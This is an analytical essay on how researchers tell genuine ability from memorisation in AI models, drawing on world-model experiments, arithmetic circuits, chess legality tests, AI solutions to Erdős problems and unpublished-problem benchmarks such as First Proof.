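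The network in the middle column is as large as the random-walk network, so size cannot explain the difference. Efficient routes use a limited set of streets in predictable ways, so a network can predict them without a complete map. The shape of the network matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped.

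### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved. Newton's laws gave the same orbits and also solved problems that Kepler's could not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network resembles Kepler or Newton. They trained one on lists of planets' positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

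They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

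The comparison is not quite fair. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit around a star, so the positions contain almost no information about a planet's own mass. The force is proportional to that mass, and only the comparison system knew it. In an unfamiliar solar system, even a network that had learned Newton's laws could not have given the right force. It could still have worked out the distance from the positions, however, and three of the five formulas leave distance out. (A formula search will also return something when the predictions are merely bad, so these formulas need not describe anything inside the network.)

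The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network had not organised what it learned around forces. The task hardly required it to, since a planet's next position follows from the shape of its orbit. The network learned to predict orbits, and calling that ability "physics" would lead people to expect too much of it.

Vafa and colleagues suspect that networks keep only as much of the situation as they need for the next step. When they trained an Othello network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Beckmann and colleagues found a related pattern in the taxi network, where intersections with the same possible turns have similar activations. They point out that this is useful because confusing two such intersections will usually still result in a legal turn.

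### Subtraction by partial rules

The networks discussed so far were each trained on one narrow domain. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied general language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced parts of a model's activity on one problem with its activity on another, such as 21 + 17, and recorded which replacements changed the answer. A neuron is a single unit in the network that becomes active for certain inputs. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right.

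Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. Others activate when one of the numbers in the problem falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this sort.

A few rules together can produce an answer that none of them produces alone. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 155 to 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, which is correct. Such a set of rules takes far less space than a table of every problem, and it can also solve problems that never appeared in training. But it has no step that works the same way for numbers of any size, as the method taught in school does.

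Researchers disagree about how complete this picture is. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) attributes addition to trigonometry, as in the network that added modulo 113. The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism, since a rule that favours every answer ending in 8 repeats every ten numbers, like a wave with a period of ten. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such repeating features but consider them only part of the mechanism. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites failures that are easier to explain with partial rules. Models that were good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, and some gave different answers when the two numbers were swapped.

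Nikankin and colleagues tested models only on problems with numbers up to about 1,000, which the models had to answer in one step. A model that writes out a long sum digit by digit only needs to add single digits, carry and keep track of its position. Partial rules could be reliable enough for each of those steps, and the written procedure would then combine the results into the full answer.

### Chess positions from familiar to random

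The developers of the leading closed models do not release the weights, so outsiders can only infer from behaviour whether such a model has learned rules or patterns. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses the fact that the rules of chess are the same in every position, while some positions are far more common than others.

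They prepared 1,500 positions in three groups of 500. The familiar ones had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the second group, a program played ten random moves for each side from the start, and the researchers discarded any position that was in the database. For the third, the program scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random over the board. The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. These are the shares of illegal moves:

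| Model | Familiar | Ten random moves each | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(The GPT rows count moves written as a start and end square, and the other two rows count moves in standard chess notation.)

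The legal moves also got worse. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost the equivalent of 0.09 pawns per move in familiar positions, 0.70 in positions reached by random moves and 1.86 in positions with scattered pieces. With little reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves in the scattered positions were no better than random ones.

Pleiss and colleagues treat the illegal moves as their best evidence, because someone who knows the rules should not forget them on a strange board. But the player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal moves. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9% of the scattered positions with a check and in only about 0.9% of those without one. Its remaining weakness was mostly in detecting or answering checks. The weaker models did get worse even without checks. GPT-4o's rate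 of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the second group to 51.7% in the third.

Claude's 72.0% is partly a benchmark artefact. It often began to reason in its answer despite instructions not to, and 200 of its 500 answers on scattered pieces reached the length limit. Of the other 300, 54.3% were illegal.

The researchers suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model remembers, because each additional token helped less in unfamiliar positions. Their own figures make this doubtful. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's illegal moves from 65.0% to 12.4% on boards that almost certainly never appeared in its training data. Harder positions also need more reasoning, which lowers the gain per token whether or not the model relies on memory. The study did not test people on the same line of text without a board, which would have been a useful comparison, and its models are no longer the strongest available.

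### Do partial rules count as an ability?

Under the standard of reliable transfer, whether an ability is genuine depends on how much of the range of inputs the model's rules cover. If Llama 3's rules give the right answer for nearly all numbers up to 1,000, the model has a genuine ability to add and subtract small numbers, but that is no reason to expect right answers for 20-digit numbers. A model with a gap in its rules also fails mainly in particular situations, while a model that had not learned the rules would fail more widely. For example, when the pieces were scattered, GPT-5's moves were almost always legal unless its king was in check.

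People who require the right internal procedure will usually reject a collection of partial rules, because it contains no single method that explains why the answers are right. But the procedure should not have to be the one people use. The network that adds modulo 113 uses sines and cosines, which people would not, and its procedure covers the whole task. The random-walk taxi network is harder to classify. It has the right map and uses it, yet its routes go wrong on long trips, so even the right procedure does not guarantee reliable results.

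Partial rules do worst when systems are judged by how efficiently they learn. Each rule covers a small part of the task and helps little with anything new, so the network has to see examples from every part. Training on 10 million solar systems did not prepare the orbit network to learn a simple law of force. The taxi network trained on 91 million random walks, more than 9,000 for every street connection in Manhattan, so even an accurate internal map can rate poorly by this standard.

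## Unsolved mathematical problems

Outsiders cannot inspect the leading closed models, but unsolved mathematical problems give them another way to rule out memorisation. A model cannot have copied a correct solution if nobody has published one. This argument depends on the problem really being unsolved, and an early claim of this kind failed because a solution already existed.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists about 1,200 of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post he later deleted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Bloom replied that "open" on his website means only that he has not seen a solution. According to eWeek's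 *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to him, that already solved the problems. Olson writes that the model repeated other people's answers as its own, but on Bloom's account it had supplied the references, so the mistake was to announce a successful literature search as a discovery.

### Discovery or retrieval

Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake two months later. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Barreto announced on Christmas Day that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. In early January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution.

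Larger searches also turned up many old solutions. A team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open, and reported in January 2026 that it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Without a careful check of the literature, the team could have reported 13 discoveries, about 70% of which would have been retrieval.

A search of the literature cannot fully rule out retrieval, since a model may have trained on a paper that nobody remembers. Researchers can rule out more by controlling what the model can access. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI agents, with and without web access, on 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved during 2026. The agents had three hours per attempt and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

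The best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 27 of the 40 problems with the web and seven without it. No other agent solved more than four without it. In 167 of the 181 successes with web access across all runs, the agent had fetched a page with a known solution. A proof of one of the problems, Erdős Problem 152, had been online since April. The agents failed in all 28 attempts at it without the live web and succeeded in 11 of 14 with it.

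The seven successes without the web could still reflect memory, because some solutions had appeared before the model's training ended. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that was true of 25 of the problems, or else another OpenAI model had produced the solution. It solved three of those 25 and four of the other 15, so possible exposure gave it no visible advantage. (The numbers are small, and the group of 15 includes the three easiest problems.)

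The scores without web access may understate the agents' ability. An agent that found a proof but could not write it in Lean got no credit, and the GPT and Claude agents usually stopped within minutes. When the harness prompted them to continue, GPT-6.1 Sol's successes rose from two to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from none to four. Barreto and Price had similarly noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

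### A result that contradicted the experts

Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing form 12 pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, even in the best arrangement, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

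Retrieval is a very unlikely explanation. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, so the literature pointed towards the wrong answer. Quanta Magazine reports that the construction uses tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, where Tim Gowers of Cambridge wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Four others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture by Erdős. If an old paper had contained the idea, specialists would probably have used it long before.

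Other Erdős problems were solved in the same months, according to Quanta Magazine. In May, Barreto, Price and several professional mathematicians used AI to settle Problem 1196, about the possible size of collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten further mathematical advances by an unreleased model named Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

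The larger collection that Yao and colleagues drew on contains 110 problems whose solutions date from 2026. One is the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that in any network without a bridge (a link whose removal would split the network), one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. For example, the loops around the six faces of a cube use each edge twice. The published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems and mentions only AI assistance for another 36.

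### What Lean checks

Lean contains a small program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. A language model can write a fluent argument with a gap that a reader may miss, but the kernel will reject the proof.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 = 0. The statement "if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*" is therefore false in Lean, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic. Lean would accept a model's disproof of it, even though the disproof doesn't apply to ordinary subtraction.

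Yao and colleagues therefore compared the theorem in each submission with their own version and ran two independent checkers. They also rejected any proof with extra axioms or the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing step. If an agent proves one of their still-open problems, they will first look for a mistake in how they stated it, because they consider that more likely than new mathematics. AI agents originally reviewed these statements, so some mistakes may remain.

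Lean also does not show where an idea came from. If a model copied a proof from a forgotten paper, the kernel would accept it as it would a new one. A proof in Lean establishes that the result is correct, but evidence that the model did not retrieve the proof has to come from the dates, the literature and the argument itself.

### Ten unpublished problems at a time

Famous solutions do not show how often a model fails. The essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes AI tools that can do some research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate, but it leaves these quantities open. Measuring the success rate requires a fixed set of problems and a record of every attempt.

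In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They had already found the answers, which they kept encrypted for a short time. Like the school problems in GSM1k, the questions had never been online before. But anyone could take part, and nobody verified how much people had helped the AI systems.

For a second batch of problems in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the systems themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human input (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved in at most eight pages but had not published. The organisers dropped two candidate problems because the answers followed quickly from existing papers. About 30 experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

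First Proof (2026) reports a third batch in October, with solutions of up to 12 pages. These are the results for six of the entries:

| Batch | System | Problems solved | Cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus, an academic harness | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
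| October | Humanize, with the open model Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

(A technical fault prevented ProofCouncil from submitting one solution in June, and the organisers think it would plausibly have been correct.)

Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A system that solves 60% of such problems in the long run would get five or fewer right about 37% of the time, and seven or more about 38% of the time. The difference between ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra could therefore be due to chance. But a system that could only reproduce published proofs would do far worse than either of them.

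The solutions show both original work and dependence on earlier papers. In June, ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes with a new argument that established a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result, and some reused the proof's labels and terminology without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that referees would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. Adapting the proof is close to the practice on near-copies that raised scores on MuSR, though the systems still had to work out how to transfer it to the new problem.

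On a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove. No system made substantial progress on that problem.

### Two hundred conjectures at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers instead of choosing problems by hand. They gave the conjectures to up to three OpenAI models in turn, passing on only those the previous model had left unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the same model. The median first attempt cost about a dollar.

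This does not mean that the models solved half of the open problems in mathematics. No expert checked the answers, and the reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. Many of the counterexamples also depended on loose wording. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. Whoever posed those conjectures had probably assumed that such cases did not count. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts as examples that a specialist would have on a standard list. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that someone had already settled in a later paper, although three of the nine included an independent argument.

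*TCSExam*, a test of 100 research tasks in theoretical computer science, gave a much less favourable result. No model solved any of its open conjectures unaided, according to *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The difference may lie in the problems, since open conjectures vary widely in difficulty. Jenne and colleagues point out that authors often publish conjectures that nobody has yet tried hard to prove, and some of these are resolved at the first serious attempt. Conjectures that specialists have tried for years to resolve are a harder test.

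### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, soon after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a letter objecting to the use of open problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), who signed the letter, introduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields.

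Their objection is about the value of a solution. KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026) explains that mathematicians value famous problems largely because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. The objection also concerns construct validity, because solving a famous problem was good evidence of new understanding in people but may be weaker evidence in a model that can try thousands of combinations of existing methods.

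*Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, without time to write them up properly or cite earlier work. The signatories also warn of plagiarism and contaminated benchmarks, according to *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The two concerns are connected, because a missing citation hides how much of a proof the model took from elsewhere. Tao calls good problems a non-renewable resource. Once a solution is public, later models can train on it, so each problem can serve as a clean test only once.

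In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but points out that many mathematicians, himself included, care about solving problems for its own sake. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in his reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), expects mathematicians to work together to understand AI proofs, as they have done with very long human ones.

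### Known techniques, search and human help

Some AI results extend a method that people had already developed. For example, all three solutions to First Proof's geometry problem in June followed an earlier paper by the problem's author. The mathematician Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told reporters that the June problems no system solved were not necessarily harder, but that their proofs were further from the published literature (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*).

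A model whose ability weakens with distance from its training data would show this pattern. But human mathematicians also build on what they know. The human solution to another of the June problems adapts a 2024 argument from a neighbouring field, and its authors thought a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks to adapt it. The unit distance construction went beyond routine adaptation, because it required an unexpected connection between two fields. In October, every problem was solved by at least one system.

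The amount of search matters too. In May, a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. If the average was $300, the run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The success rate was only 2.5%, so someone who heard only about the nine solutions would greatly overestimate the agent's reliability.

Search alone cannot explain the solutions, however. If a proof has 100 steps and each step has ten plausible continuations, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs, far too many for any computer to try. An agent that finds a valid one after a few hundred dollars' worth of attempts must be very good at choosing which steps to try. Heavy search is therefore a reason to think the ability is less reliable, but not a reason to think it is absent.

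People often choose the problem, write the prompts and decide which attempts to pursue. Price had a fresh copy of the model check each proposed solution and repeated this until the result looked sound. He says he could not have verified the mathematics himself, so the mathematical ideas probably did not come from him. First Proof's tests allowed no human help, but they do not show whether a model could manage without it on a problem whose solution runs much longer than 12 pages.

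### Skills that no program can check

According to 凤凰网, Tao told *Nature* that AI makes errors nobody can verify in almost every field except mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Automatic checking also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, so a model could become excellent at proofs without improving as much at work whose quality is harder to score. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

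Some evidence from mathematics suggests that models learn only what a program can check. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems, but the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil solved nine, yet about a third of its solutions received negative average scores for their writing. Lean, a program that checks proofs, cannot assess citations or writing. However, developers may have put less effort into these skills, so the results do not prove the claim.

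Gowers leads a group that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He writes that language models now prove interesting theorems without using any of the group's insights. Someone who requires a humanlike procedure could therefore decline to call this ability genuine, but it is well supported by the standard of reliable transfer. This evidence does not yet cover everything that mathematicians do. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, and they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can do it.
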